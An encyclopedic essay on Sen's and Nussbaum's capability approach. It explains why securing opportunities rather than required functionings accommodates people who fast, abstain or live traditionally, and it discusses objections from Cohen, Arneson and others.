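# Capabilities rather than functionings as a way to accommodate cultural and religious diversity

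## What are capabilities and functionings?

The capability approach is a way of judging how well people live, and how just their societies are, by what each person is able to do and be. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it. The main alternatives are to judge a society by its income or by how satisfied its people feel. The United Nations Development Programme uses the idea in its annual Human Development Reports, which compare the quality of life in different countries.

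Sen and Nussbaum both hold that governments should secure opportunities and leave each person to decide which to use. Nussbaum ties this to respect for citizens' many religious and secular views of life, since a government can ensure that everyone has food without making anyone break a fast.

### The faster and the starving person

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, voting or praying. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it. In *The Standard of Living*, the text of lectures he gave in 1985, Sen (2024) explains the difference with two people who are both starving. One is very poor and has nothing to eat. The other is religious and has chosen to fast. Sen assumes that both are equally undernourished, so a survey of nutrition would record no difference between them.

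In a later essay, Sen (1988), in *The Concept of Development*, defines a person's capability as the set of all the combinations of functionings from which she can choose. This is her capability set. Two small invented sets show what the definition adds. Suppose that only two things about a life matter: whether the person is nourished, and whether she joins in communal prayer. The faster can choose any of four combinations:

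F = {(nourished, prays), (nourished, does not pray), (undernourished, prays), (undernourished, does not pray)}

The starving person has two:

S = {(undernourished, prays), (undernourished, does not pray)}

If both of them choose (undernourished, prays), they achieve the same nutrition and prayer, but their sets differ because F contains everything in S plus the two combinations in which the person eats. The starving person has some freedom, since she can pray or stay away, but none of her options will feed her. Sen also suggests including the alternatives in the description of the functioning, so that fasting and starving count as different "refined" functionings.

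A capability set is made of combinations of functionings because opportunities that are open one at a time may not be open together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a poor single parent in a country with few social services. She could take a job that feeds her family but has long hours and a long commute, or stay at home and look after her children properly. Each option is open to her, but no combination in her capability set contains both. A questionnaire that asked about jobs and child care separately would miss this.

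The number of options a person has does not measure their freedom either. Sen points out that if x is better than y, and y is better than z, a person choosing between x and z is better placed than one choosing between y and z, though each has two options. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives his example of malaria. Ridding a region of the disease does not add to the number of options there, since people can no longer choose to live in a malarial area, but it enlarges their capability by improving the lives they can choose among.

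An opportunity also has to be real to count as a capability. A woman with the legal right to vote lacks the capability to vote if she has no way to reach a polling station 200 kilometres away. Capabilities can also depend on other people's choices. Robeyns's *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (2017) describes a teenager whose family can afford higher education for only one child. He has the capability to go to university only if none of his older siblings has already gone.

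### What turns a resource into a functioning

Sen looks past income because the same goods do different things for different people. In one of his examples, A is richer than B and eats more, but A has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and so is worse nourished. Sen thinks A clearly does not have the higher standard of living. Conversion factors are the things that determine how much functioning a person gets from a resource.

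Robeyns sorts the factors that affect what a person can do with a resource into three kinds, using a bicycle as an example. How much a bicycle helps its owner get around depends on whether she is fit and has learned to ride (personal factors), whether local custom lets women cycle (a social factor), and whether there are decent roads (an environmental factor). Governments can change many of these factors. A woman who owns a bicycle but is forbidden by custom to ride it has the resource but lacks the capability, and a second bicycle would not help her.

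Custom also affects how much people need. Sen lists the use of food in ceremonies and festivals among the reasons one household may need more food than another to be equally well nourished. He also cites Adam Smith's observation that the clothes and shoes a person needs to appear in public without shame vary from one society to the next. The capability is the same everywhere, but the goods people need to achieve it depend on where they live.

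### Internal and combined capabilities

A person can lack an opportunity because of something about herself or her surroundings. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) distinguishes internal capabilities from combined capabilities. Internal capabilities are a person's trained and developed abilities and states, including her skills, learning, health and confidence. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the political, social and economic conditions in which she can choose to use it. Sen uses "capabilities" to mean combined capabilities.

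Religion is one of her examples. Many people know a faith and could live by it, but their government does not protect its exercise. Where the state forbids their worship, they have the internal capability but lack the combined one. Conversely, a woman may live in a country where anyone can criticise the government but never have learned to think critically or speak in public. She also lacks the combined capability, but she needs schooling, whereas believers under a ban need a change in the law.

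Nussbaum admits that the distinction between internal and combined capabilities is not sharp. People usually acquire an ability by exercising it, and may lose it when they have no chance to exercise it. A long enough ban on a religion will therefore damage the internal capability too, because fewer people will grow up knowing how to practise the faith.

### Nussbaum's list and the threshold

Nothing so far settles which capabilities a government should secure. Robeyns insists that the two basic terms are neutral: violence is a functioning, and a country that never punishes rape gives some of its people the capability to commit it. Nussbaum agrees that one has to choose, and that human nature will not do the choosing. Children are born with a capacity for cruelty, and nobody thinks a child deformed because her upbringing stunted it. Nor does a child suffer an injustice if no one teaches her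 to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. Nussbaum's test is whether a life without the capability would be worthy of human dignity. She arrives at ten central capabilities:

1. Life: being able to live to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: being able to have good health, adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: being able to move about freely, safe from assault, and to make choices about sex and reproduction.
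4. Senses, imagination and thought: being able to use the mind in a way that education has cultivated, with freedom of expression and of religious exercise.
5. Emotions: being able to love, to grieve and to feel justified anger.
6. Practical reason: being able to form a view of what is good and to plan one's own life, which includes liberty of conscience.
7. Affiliation: being able to live with and for others, and having the social conditions of self-respect, without discrimination by race, sex, caste or religion, among other grounds.
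8. Other species: being able to live in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: being able to laugh and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: being able to take part in politics, to hold property and to seek work on equal terms with others.

For each of the ten capabilities on her list, Nussbaum sets a threshold below which a person is being treated unjustly. A minimally just society brings every citizen above all ten thresholds. Plenty of one capability does not make up for a shortage of another, so a well-fed and comfortable person whose government has violated her religious freedom still suffers an injustice. Nussbaum is explicit that the threshold is a level of freedom to choose and act, and that nobody has to be forced to function to reach it.

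She leaves the exact level to each nation, within limits, and thinks it should be demanding without being utopian. She holds that an ample minimum is not enough for some items, because equal dignity requires equal votes and equal religious freedom. Her example of unequal religious freedom is a country that arranges its working week around the Christian holy day, where employers dismiss Jews and Seventh-day Adventists who refuse to work on Saturdays. These minorities have some religious freedom, but less than the majority. She is less sure that justice demands equal housing.

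Two capabilities can also conflict. Poor parents in parts of India keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages. Nussbaum calls such choices tragic because every option wrongs someone, and she asks governments to look for ways to prevent them. The state of Kerala did this by offering flexible school hours and a free midday meal worth more than a child's lost earnings.

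### Why Sen has no list

Sen uses capabilities mainly to compare how well people live, across countries or between groups such as men and women, and he sets neither a fixed list nor a threshold. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) argues that different purposes call for different selections of capabilities, and that public discussion should choose and weigh them each time. Measuring poverty, for example, may require a different selection than assessing human rights. He compares a list fixed for every purpose to a "mausoleum". He also thinks the people concerned, not philosophers, have the authority to decide what sort of life they have reason to value.

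Sen thinks public discussion can yield judgments even though it rarely ends in full agreement. Suppose one unit of health is worth 1 and one unit of literacy is worth w, and four citizens put w at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. A life with one unit of literacy and two of health is worth w + 2, while a life with two of literacy and one of health is worth 2w + 1. The life with more health is worth more whenever w is below 1, so all four citizens prefer it even though they disagree about w.

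Nussbaum accepts that Sen doesn't need a list of capabilities when he is only making comparisons. But he also uses capabilities when he writes about justice and democracy, and there she doubts that it is wise to avoid saying which ones matter most. Sen thinks capabilities could provide a complete assessment of the quality of life in a country, whereas Nussbaum states only a minimum that justice requires and has so far left open how to treat inequalities above it.

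### Paternalism, perfectionism and political liberalism

Both of them want to avoid paternalism and perfectionism, which a government with a view about good lives may easily fall into. Paternalism is interfering with someone's liberty for her own good, as when a government makes people go to the doctor for the sake of their health. Philosophers call it soft if the person's choice is not voluntary and hard if it is. Perfectionism is basing public policy on a particular view of what makes a life good. A government that funds only the ways of life it thinks noble is perfectionist, even if it coerces nobody.

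Sen argues that the question of paternalism arises only when someone overrides a person's own judgment of her life. Economists sometimes also call it paternalistic to measure her welfare by something other than her satisfaction, but her judgment of her life can differ from how happy she is with it. A poor woman may be cheerful and still judge that she lives badly. Coercion can also be wrong even when it doesn't change what a person does. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2020) imagines a woman, Natasha, who has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to go out. They violate her freedom even though she does what she had already chosen to do.

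It is less clear whether Sen escapes perfectionism. Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that he does not, partly because Sen treats public deliberation as valuable even though that value did not itself come from deliberation. This seems right, although a commitment to public deliberation assumes much less about what makes a life good than a commitment to ten named capabilities does.

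Nussbaum, who does name the central capabilities, relies on political liberalism, as did the philosopher John Rawls. On this view, the basic principles of a state should be ones that citizens of different faiths, and of none, can accept for political purposes only, each for reasons drawn from their own view of life. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. A believer can therefore accept that the state must put good health within everyone's reach without agreeing that health matters more than holiness, or that he should use a clinic himself.

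## How does aiming at capabilities make room for people who fast, abstain or live traditionally?

A believer may accept public clinics that he doesn't use but oppose a law that would make him attend one. Nussbaum's case for making capabilities the goal of public policy rests on this difference. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) gives the example of the American Amish, a traditional Christian community whose members think it wrong to take part in political life but endorse citizens' right to vote. A law that compelled them to vote would violate their religion. Similarly, many people who support the free exercise of religion would object if the state forced everyone to worship.

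### The argument in steps

Nussbaum makes the argument in several works, always in ordinary prose. In numbered steps it runs roughly as follows:

1. Some opportunities, such as being able to eat adequately or to take part in politics, matter in any human life.
2. People reasonably disagree about whether and how to use these opportunities, often for religious reasons.
3. A government that requires everyone to use them overrides the religion or conscience of some citizens.
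4. A government that secures only the opportunities overrides nobody's religion or conscience.
5. A government should not override religion or conscience when it can secure what matters without doing so.
6. So the goal of public policy should be the opportunity (the capability) and not its use (the functioning).

Without step 1, a government would have no reason to secure these opportunities rather than others. Nussbaum (1997), in *Capabilities and Human Rights*, supports this step by comparing her list of capabilities to Rawls's primary goods, the things citizens need whatever their plans in life. She argues that it is always rational to want the capabilities, and that having the chance to live differently hardly harms people whose plans leave some of them unused.

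Most people want to eat, so a law requiring them to eat adequately would barely affect them, but it would make someone who fasts a lawbreaker. A government could try to avoid this by exempting people with religious objections. Officials would then have to decide whose reasons were good enough, and Nussbaum's examples include people who abstain for non-religious reasons.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. If securing an opportunity offended as many consciences as requiring its use, the argument would give no reason to prefer capabilities. Step 4 is also the easiest to refute, because it applies to everyone. A father who thinks girls should not be taught to read will object to his daughter having the opportunity, whether or not she uses it. Nussbaum can answer that the father's conscience governs his own life, not his daughter's. A taxpayer who thinks it sinful to pay for a clinic that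 offers contraception is a harder case, because the policy requires her to pay.

A safer claim is that securing opportunities overrides far fewer people than requiring their use does, and overrides them less, because nobody has to eat, vote or pray against their conscience. This weaker claim still makes capability the better goal for anyone who accepts the argument's other steps.

### How Nussbaum's reasons changed

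Nussbaum's conclusion has changed less over the years than her reasons for it. In her 1990 essay *Aristotelian Social Democracy*, she argued that political institutions should develop citizens' capabilities and give everyone access to the circumstances that good human functioning requires. She started from Aristotle and from an account of what makes a human life good, which she called "thick" and "vague" in contrast to Rawls's "thin" theory of the good.

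In a 1992 article, *Human Functioning and Social Justice*, Nussbaum asked which things are so important that we would not count a life without them as human. Her answer included food, shelter, mobility, sexual satisfaction, practical reason, affiliation and play. She made "capability to function, not actual functioning" the goal of legislation, and she did not want governments to push citizens into ways of life that she valued. *Capabilities for All?* (Begon 2017) traces how the theory developed from there.

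Begon reports that critics attacked this position from opposite sides. Some thought Nussbaum was imposing her own idea of a flourishing life. Others asked why, if she knew what a flourishing life contained, she was not concerned with whether people actually led one. That question is fair, because Nussbaum agrees that functionings make a life fully human. She wrote in 1997 that we could hardly applaud a life with no functioning in it, however many opportunities it contained.

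Nussbaum begins her answer in that article with a deeply religious person who prefers strenuous fasting to being well nourished, a person who prefers a celibate life to one that includes sex, and a person whose dedication to work leaves no time for play. She asks whether her list implies that these lives are not fully human, and whether governments should nudge or push people out of them. She answers no to both.

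She argues this mainly from the importance of practical reason, the ability to plan one's own life. She thinks practical reason shapes all the other functionings and makes them human rather than merely animal. On this view, people who eat or play only because the state requires it miss part of what makes those activities worth doing.

Nussbaum also distinguishes the workaholic from people who have no time to play because the law sets no proper limit on working hours, or because they do a second day's work at home after a paid job, as many women do. A survey of how people spend their time might find no play in any of these lives, though only the workaholic could have played.

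Begon shows that Nussbaum had moved towards political liberalism by the time of *Women and Human Development* (2000). Nussbaum wanted to avoid being "dictatorial about the good" and to leave people plenty of liberty to pursue their own ideas of what is valuable. She still held that the central capabilities matter in any human life, and she made a few exceptions where governments may promote a functioning, as they do with health and safety rules.

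In the 2003 article, Nussbaum tries to make her list acceptable to people of different cultures in six ways, one of which is choosing capability as the target. The list is also open to revision, and its items are general enough for each nation to work out in its own way, so Germany may restrict speech more than the United States does. It rests on no religious or metaphysical doctrine, and it includes the freedoms of speech, association and conscience. Finally, she separates whether the list is justified from who may enforce it. She thinks the list gives grounds for persuading other countries, but that sanctions or military action are right only in response to crimes against humanity.

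In 2011 Nussbaum wrote that there is a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting health capabilities, since only the second respects how a person has chosen to live.

The change of reasons matters to some traditional believers. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience may reject the argument from practical reason because she does not agree that planning one's own life is what makes a life human. She can still agree that the state should not decide whether she keeps her vow.

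### Sen's version

Sen reaches a similar conclusion from a question about measurement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving, and concludes that evaluation must consider both functionings and capabilities. Nussbaum also credits Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999) with showing how much it matters whether a policy pushes people into functionings or leaves the choice to them.

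An official could record that a person chose to fast, admire the choice, and still think that the state should feed her. Getting from Sen's point about measurement to Nussbaum's conclusion about policy therefore also requires the moral claim in step 5, that governments should not override conscience when they can avoid it. Sen accepts something close to this claim. In a 1994 magazine article that Nussbaum quotes, he traces the importance of political rights to "the respect that we owe each other as fellow human beings".

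### Why respect, and not only welfare

One could try to defend step 5 on grounds of welfare alone. People often know better than officials what is good for them, and some functionings, such as attending church, are worth little without conviction, which a government cannot force.

This defence works less well for food, because a meal nourishes a person whether or not she wanted it. Someone on a long fast may be damaging her health. If welfare were all that mattered, a government would have a reason to stop the fast whenever that damage outweighed the value to her of choosing for herself.

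Nussbaum therefore also appeals to respect. She describes citizens as "dignified free beings who shape their own lives", and holds that respecting their freedom requires letting them decide how to use their capabilities. A person who fasts is entitled to decide to do so even if it turns out badly for her. A government that overrode her decision would wrong her, though it might also improve her health.

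Nussbaum argues that a government can't respect people's choices just by leaving them alone, because the power to choose depends on material and social conditions. A hungry or uneducated person has fewer lives to choose among, and may never have had the chance to think about which she wants. So the government has to provide food and schools without telling people how to use them.

### A food programme judged in three ways

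Suppose that a town opens a public canteen, which cooks one midday meal a day for each resident and sells it at a low price. Officials could judge the programme by the food it delivers, by the meals people eat, or by whether each resident has real access to adequate food, meaning that she could eat adequately if she chose to, on terms she can accept. They would reach different verdicts on four of the residents:

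| Resident | Food delivered | Meals eaten | Real access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A woman who cannot afford the meal | Success | Failure | Failure |
| A Muslim who is fasting in Ramadan | Success | Failure | Success, if she can eat after sunset |
| An observant Jew, when no meal is kosher | Success | Failure, unless hunger makes him eat | Failure |
| A man who spends his food money on a temple | Success | Failure | Success |

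Officials who look only at deliveries record four successes, because the kitchen cooked a meal for everyone, and they miss the woman who cannot pay. Sen made a related point about famines in 1981. As Reddy and Daoud explain in *Entitlements and Capabilities*, he asked how each person gets command over food, for example by growing it, buying it or receiving it from the state. People can starve because they have lost the means to buy food, even when the amount available has not fallen.

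Counting meals eaten reveals her problem, but it doesn't distinguish her from the Muslim resident, who also eats no lunch during the month of Ramadan, when Muslims fast from dawn to sunset. Officials who wanted to raise the count would have a reason to press the Muslim resident to eat, and force-feeding her would raise it just as well. Reddy and Daoud think it would be perverse to say that a force-fed person has command over food, because having command over something plausibly includes being able to refuse it.

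Officials who assess people's access to food don't need to worry when a woman fasting for Ramadan skips lunch at the canteen. But they do need to check that she can eat after sunset. If she depends on the canteen and it closes in the afternoon, she has no meal when her fast ends, so the programme has not given her access to food. It would need to serve an evening meal during Ramadan.

The observant Jew shows why the terms of access matter. Jewish dietary law forbids him the food on offer, which leaves him with three combinations to choose from:

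K = {(nourished, breaks the law), (undernourished, breaks the law), (undernourished, keeps the law)}

He cannot be nourished while keeping the law, and a kosher meal would let him do both. If hunger drives him to eat the ordinary lunch, officials who count meals will record a success even though he has given up his religious practice. Nussbaum does not let adequate food make up for a lack of religious freedom, and she expects each society to specify the items on her list of capabilities in light of local beliefs. In a town with Jewish residents, that would mean providing food their religion permits.

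Reddy and Daoud take a similar view of a person who can get enough food only by eating what her society stigmatises or by doing something demeaning. They say she may have enough food at her command in a strict sense, but lacks the conditions of a flourishing life. They are more cautious about norms that forbid certain foods. Such norms affect what counts as enough when people think the norms deserve recognition, which Reddy and Daoud call somewhat controversial. Someone therefore has to decide which norms deserve recognition. Religious dietary laws are among the easier cases for Nussbaum, because religious freedom is already on her list of capabilities.

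In *Preference and urgency*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) considers a man who is willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. A canteen where this man could buy lunch meets the standard of access, even if he prefers to spend the money on the monument, and nobody should stop him from doing so.

Suppose he then asks the town to give him the price of his uneaten lunches for the monument. Scanlon denies that the man's willingness to go hungry makes his claim to help with the monument as strong as a claim to help in getting enough to eat. In Scanlon's view, we seem to judge the urgency of people's claims by objective standards, not by how strongly they want something. He admits that the reasons for doing so seem inconclusive and possibly circular. This is also a difficulty for step 1 of Nussbaum's argument, which needs a standard of importance that does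 not depend on how much each person wants a thing.

The Jewish resident and the temple builder both appeal to their religion, but there is a reason to provide kosher meals and not stone. Without a kosher meal, the resident cannot be nourished and keep his faith, whereas the builder already has the means to eat and is asking for help with something else. The builder still has claims under religious freedom and property rights, including a claim to worship and to build on the same terms as other people. Scanlon's example does not settle what he would be owed if his community had nowhere to worship at all. That case would be closer, because he would be asking for access to something on the list.

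People's access to food is harder to measure than what they eat. Nussbaum concedes that it is sometimes easier to find out how healthy people are than how healthy they are able to be, and that one must to some extent work with the information available. The town's officials could count the uneaten lunches and then ask residents why they did not eat them.

### Harmful practices and the claims of groups

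The argument protects people who decline an opportunity for themselves, though it does not imply that every traditional practice is acceptable. Nussbaum does not object to celibacy, but she condemns female genital mutilation because it takes away a woman's opportunity to choose sexual functioning. It also takes away her opportunity to choose celibacy, since she no longer has the alternative.

The argument does not imply that every freedom is worth protecting. Nussbaum points out that some freedoms are inherently unjust, such as a husband's freedom to rape his wife without penalty or an employer's freedom to discriminate by race or religion. She also denies that a nation's traditions determine what its citizens are owed. If a country believes that women need no education, she thinks it is right to tell its government that it is mistaken.

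Nussbaum holds that the entitlements to capabilities belong to individuals, and to groups only derivatively. In her view, policies aimed at groups, such as affirmative action, are justified only as a means of giving individuals capabilities. She criticises governments that support the family as a unit without looking at what each member is able to do and be. If the town gave weekly rations to heads of households, a household might receive enough food for everyone while the daughters went hungry. The programme would have failed the daughters, even if their parents said that girls in their community had always eaten last.

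The same principle limits what a religious community can do in its members' name. An Amish citizen who does not vote is declining an opportunity that belongs to her. If she later decides to vote, her elders may disapprove, but they have no right to decline on her behalf.

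## What does an option do for someone who will never take it?

The right to vote is clearly useful to an Amish citizen who may one day decide to vote. Its value is less clear for her neighbour, who has never voted, never will, and would be ashamed to. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen holds that having valuable options matters whether or not people take them up. Several philosophers doubt this. Some think an option is worthless to a person who will never use it, and others think it can harm her or her community.

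### The value of a set of options

Economists often value a set of options by the best thing in it. Saith (2001), in *Capabilities*, a paper on how to apply Sen's approach to poverty, calls this elementary evaluation. If v(x) is the value of an option x, and V(S) is the value of a set S, then:

V(S) = the highest v(x) among the options x in S

Suppose that v follows a committed faster's own ranking, so that v(fast) is greater than v(eat). Then:

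V({fast}) = v(fast)

V({fast, eat}) = v(fast)

The option of eating adds nothing to the value of her set. By this measure, a government that emptied every shop in town would not make her worse off, because she was not going to eat. Saith points out that, in general, a set can shrink without losing value as long as its best element remains.

By the same measure, Natasha loses nothing when she is ordered to go out after already deciding to, because she still gets the option she ranked highest and V stays the same. Sen, however, describes her loss as a violation of the "process aspect" of her freedom, which concerns how she comes to go out.

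The value of the option depends on whose ranking v follows. If officials rank the options by health, v(eat) is greater than v(fast), so the option of eating raises the value of the faster's set. But it does so by adding a life she rejects, and the officials will conclude that she is making a mistake by fasting. Saith, following Sen, notes that people often choose for reasons other than their own well-being, such as an obligation to someone else, so a person may not choose the option that is best for her. Someone who fasts out of duty to God may agree that eating would be better for her health. The officials can then treat the food as worthless to her or treat her fast as an error, and Nussbaum wants to do neither.

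One solution is to value the whole set, including the options the person does not choose. Sen has suggested that one set is at least as good as another if every option in the second can be matched with one in the first that is at least as good. On this test {fast, eat} is at least as good as {fast}, but many pairs of sets cannot be ranked. Saith describes a way to rank every pair by the number of options as well as the best one. This puts {fast, eat} ahead of {fast}, but it counts a trivial option as much as an important one.

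Saith reports an example from the economists Brandolini and D'Alessio, in which one central-bank economist could have been an artist and another could have been an academic economist. Each had one alternative, but the first seems to have had more choice, so Brandolini and D'Alessio would consider how different the options are. By that standard, access to food adds a good deal to a faster's options, because eating is very different from fasting, whereas a second brand of rice would add almost nothing. Someone still has to judge which differences are important, and Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is partly an attempt to do that.

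### Describing the fast differently

Sen's other way out keeps the best-element rule and changes the description of the options. A refined functioning includes the alternatives the person had. Tiraferri and Zoli (2005), in *The evaluation of well-being in the functioning-capability space*, write it as (b|S), which means achieving b when the set of options was S. The faster's two situations then contain different achievements:

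(fast | {fast}), when there is no food

(fast | {fast, eat}), when there is food and she declines it

If declining food is worth more to someone than going hungry when there is none, she is better off with food available, even though she never eats it.

Many religious practices involve refusing an option, so they require that the option exist. A Muslim who fasts in Ramadan is abstaining from food, which she could not do if she had none. This argument is less convincing when a practice doesn't involve refusing anything. A woman who weaves as her grandmother did may care only about the weaving, and may never have thought about the machine-made cloth in the shops.

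The new notation also does not prove that the alternatives have value. Tiraferri and Zoli imagine a person who can choose among a, b, c and d, chooses a, and then loses the other three options. They think we must agree that she is worse off, but someone who believes that an unused option is worthless will assign (a|{a}) and (a|{a, b, c, d}) the same value.

Even someone who accepts that alternatives have value must decide how much. Tiraferri and Zoli propose multiplying the value of a person's achievement by a factor for her freedom of choice. With invented numbers, suppose that being nourished is worth 3 and being undernourished 1, and that the factor is 2 for people who have alternatives and 1 for those who have none:

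| Person | Achievement | Freedom factor | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eats by choice | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Fed by force | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Fasts by choice | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Starves | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faster now scores higher than the starving person, as Sen wanted, but lower than someone fed by force. Officials who wanted to raise the total would still have a reason to force-feed her unless the factor for having alternatives is at least 3. Counting freedom as one good among others is therefore not enough to protect her.

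Officials would also have to find out how free a fasting person was to eat. Tiraferri and Zoli estimate freedom from what people of the same age, sex or location achieve, assuming that a group's achievements reflect its members' opportunities. In a town where most people were fasting, applying this method to a nutrition survey would make everyone look less free than they are. Saith suggests asking people directly whether they had alternatives, or whether they feel deprived of what they lack. Schokkaert and Van Ootegem used a questionnaire of this kind in Belgium to collect information on 46 refined functionings, though people who have adapted their preferences to their circumstances may answer that they lack nothing.

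### Should capabilities be the measure at all?

The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues in *Capabilities, Functionings and Refined Functionings* (2006) that refined functionings are a better measure than capabilities alone. Defenders of capabilities often say that capabilities take account of freedom and contain at least as much information as functionings do. Fleurbaey disputes the second claim.

For example, the faster's brother may have the same capability set F, with its four combinations of nourishment and prayer, and eat three meals a day. A record of their capability sets would not distinguish them, and an official could tell who was eating only by knowing what each of them preferred. Refined functionings show both who was eating and what else each of them could have done.

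Fleurbaey also thinks that achievements, and not only opportunities, may matter in evaluating a society. That could worry an abstainer, because her undernourishment would be counted again. But counting achievements can also help people who have not chosen to abstain. If a canteen is open to everyone and half the town stays away, officials who looked only at access would have no reason to ask why. Some residents may be fasting, while others may be ill or too ashamed to queue, and those who are ashamed may lack access after all.

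Officials can therefore measure refined functionings and still make capabilities the goal of policy. This is straightforward if they use achievements only as evidence about opportunities. If achievements are also valuable in themselves, officials need another reason not to promote them, particularly where they could do so cheaply and without force. Nussbaum's appeal to respect provides such a reason.

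### Benefits that people do not choose

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought the word "capability" left out much of what goods do for people. A baby benefits from food without exercising any ability to obtain it, and people benefit when someone else drains the swamp where malarial mosquitoes breed. Cohen also describes a hospital patient who lies in bed and is fed through a tube. He accused Sen of "athleticism", which *Hybrid wellbeing and the value of freedom* (Intropi, 2025) explains as the view that well-being always involves action.

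Defenders of Sen answer that a person can have freedom without controlling what happens. In an account that Intropi quotes, the political philosopher Serena Olsaretti writes that someone's freedom increases "in effect" when others do for her what she would choose to have done, even if she never makes the choice. Most people would choose to live without malaria, so draining the swamp gives them effective freedom.

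This answer covers most public health measures, but it depends on what each person would choose. Suppose a town adds iodine to all the salt on sale to prevent goitre. Most residents would have agreed to this, but one has a religious objection to additives. She receives a benefit she didn't want, and she cannot avoid it as she could avoid a clinic. The town could respect her objection by keeping some plain salt in the shops. A passive benefit is an opportunity for everyone only if people can refuse it.

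Intropi reaches a similar conclusion by drawing on the philosopher Matthew Kramer, who argues that, with some exceptions, nobody can take away a person's freedom to abstain from an action. Intropi imagines a jailer who wants a prisoner to eat vegetables and moves the prisoner's jaw to make him chew. The prisoner can still stop acting altogether and let this happen. The vegetables then go into his stomach, but he has not eaten them.

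If well-being consisted only of actions, people would always be free to forgo it, and that freedom would need no protection. But the prisoner is nourished whether or not he acts. Intropi concludes that people need protection from receiving benefits against their will, as well as the freedom to do things that damage their own well-being. Cohen's objection therefore supports the abstainer in one respect, because being able to eat gives someone who is fasting control over whether she is nourished only if she can also stop other people from feeding her.

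### Is an unused option a waste?

The American philosopher Richard Arneson objects that a capability that improves nobody's life is pointless. If a good life consists in being healthy and educated, the opportunity to be healthy or educated matters because people use it. Suppose a council can either repair a school that children attend or build a sports field beside a monastery whose monks will never play on it. The field would enlarge the monks' capability sets, but the money spent on it would do no one any good.

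An option can benefit someone who expects never to take it, partly because she may turn out to be wrong. A monk may leave the monastery, and a faster may fall ill or lose her faith. If p is the probability that the faster will one day want to eat, and g is what she would then gain from being able to, the option has an expected value of p × g. This is zero only if there is no chance that she will ever want to eat. A government might reasonably secure food for every resident, including those who say they will never want it, since it cannot tell which of them will turn out to be wrong.

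That answer relies on Arneson's assumption that an option is worth only what it will eventually produce. The example of voting suggests this is false. Suppose a state removed from the electoral register every Amish adult who had sworn never to vote, and all of them would have kept their word. No election would come out differently, but the state would still have wronged them by giving them fewer rights than other citizens.

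Arneson could reply that taking the right to vote away from people who never vote insults them and so makes their lives worse, which means that having the right does improve their lives. But the state would wrong them even if a clerk quietly removed their names from the electoral roll and nobody ever found out, so their entitlement to the vote does not depend on how much they would gain from having it.

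Voting is a favourable example for Nussbaum because keeping a name on a register costs very little, while a hospital costs much more. In a village where everyone refuses modern medicine, a government could secure access without building a hospital, for instance by promising transport and a bed in the next town to any villager who asked. Villagers would then have a real opportunity, and few resources would be wasted. If even this would take treatment away from someone who wanted it, Arneson's objection is a good reason to treat that person first. The objection affects how and in what order governments should secure opportunities more than whether citizens are entitled to them.

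### Does freedom make people value what they do?

Olsaretti gives a different reason for thinking that unused options improve lives. She starts from a hybrid account of well-being, on which something adds to a person's well-being only if it is objectively good and she also endorses it, meaning that she has a positive attitude towards it. Her argument runs as follows:

1. A functioning adds to a person's well-being only if it is good and she endorses it.
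2. People are less likely to endorse a functioning when others force it on them.
3. People are better placed to choose a functioning freely when they could also forgo it.
4. So people's well-being is best served by the freedom to achieve good functionings together with the freedom to forgo them.

Olsaretti counts a person as forced to do something when she does it because she has no acceptable alternative, for example because the punishment for refusing is severe. If Olsaretti is right, the freedom to stay at home on Sunday benefits a person who goes to church every week, because it makes her more likely to go willingly.

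Intropi illustrates step 2 with a flight attendant who exercises every week because her airline will take her off flights if she gains weight. Without that threat, she would still have exercised, wholeheartedly and for her own good. Now she does it for her job, and may endorse it less or not at all. Intropi then considers options that are removed rather than penalized. A state that made it impossible to produce cigarettes might make smoking more attractive to some people, and someone whose relatives locked the door at every Christmas gathering might come to despise the gatherings.

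Intropi concludes that on the hybrid account people generally have an interest in the freedom to "dysfunction", meaning to do things that damage their own well-being. This freedom goes further than Olsaretti's freedom to forgo a good. The freedom to forgo exercise lets a person sit still, but the freedom to dysfunction would also let her overeat.

One objection is that falsely believing you are free would benefit you as much as being free. If the relatives locked the door without telling anyone, a guest who thought she could leave would enjoy Christmas just as much. Intropi answers that people usually know what they are free to do, and that a liberal state should not deceive them. The second answer is correct, but it rests on the wrongness of manipulation, not on well-being. A defence based only on endorsement would permit the deception if the state could keep it up.

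Intropi also tests the argument against items on Nussbaum's list. It works well for religion, since people are better placed to endorse a faith if they could have joined an atheist group instead, but badly for life, since most people would still be glad to be alive if someone made suicide impossible. Olsaretti herself accepts that people may endorse being well nourished even when they have no choice about it. Intropi notes that the philosopher Joseph Raz goes further, holding that meeting someone's biological needs benefits her whether or not she endorses it.

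So the argument, like other defences based on welfare, is weakest for food. But Intropi bases this exception on an average person with standard psychological reactions. A woman force-fed by officials during a holy fast would probably not endorse being nourished that day. The exception applies mainly to people who would have eaten anyway, though it also means that endorsement gives little reason to oppose a general rule with exemptions.

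Intropi's last argument is that officials who see a person attending a place of worship have more reason to think she endorses it if she could have stayed away. If she had no alternative, they could find out only by asking about her beliefs, which a liberal state should be reluctant to do. Intropi takes this as support for Ian Carter's view that freedom has value as such. The argument does explain why officials should want people to have alternatives, but the benefit goes to the officials and not to the worshipper.

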